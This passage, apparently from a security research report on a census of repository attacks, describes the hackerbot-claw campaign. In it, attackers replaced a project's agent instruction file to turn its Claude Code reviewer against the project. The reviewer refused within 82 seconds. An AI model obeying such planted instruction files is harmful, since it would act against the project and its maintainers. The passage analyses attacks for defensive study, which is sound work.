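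The census also excludes source code, commit messages and agent instruction files. Attackers have used instruction files at least once, in the hackerbot-claw campaign, when they replaced a project's instruction file to turn its Claude Code reviewer against it. According to Pillar Security, Claude detected and refused the instructions within 82 seconds. The attackers also exploited ordinary workflow flaws elsewhere in the campaign, and Datadog Security Labs reports that they ran their own code in more than half of the repositories they targeted. This one case suggests why attackers might still prefer the shell, but it can't show how often they try instruction files.

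None of the counts include private repositories, because researchers can't search them. The malware in the November campaign had settings for private repositories, so it may have run in some of them.
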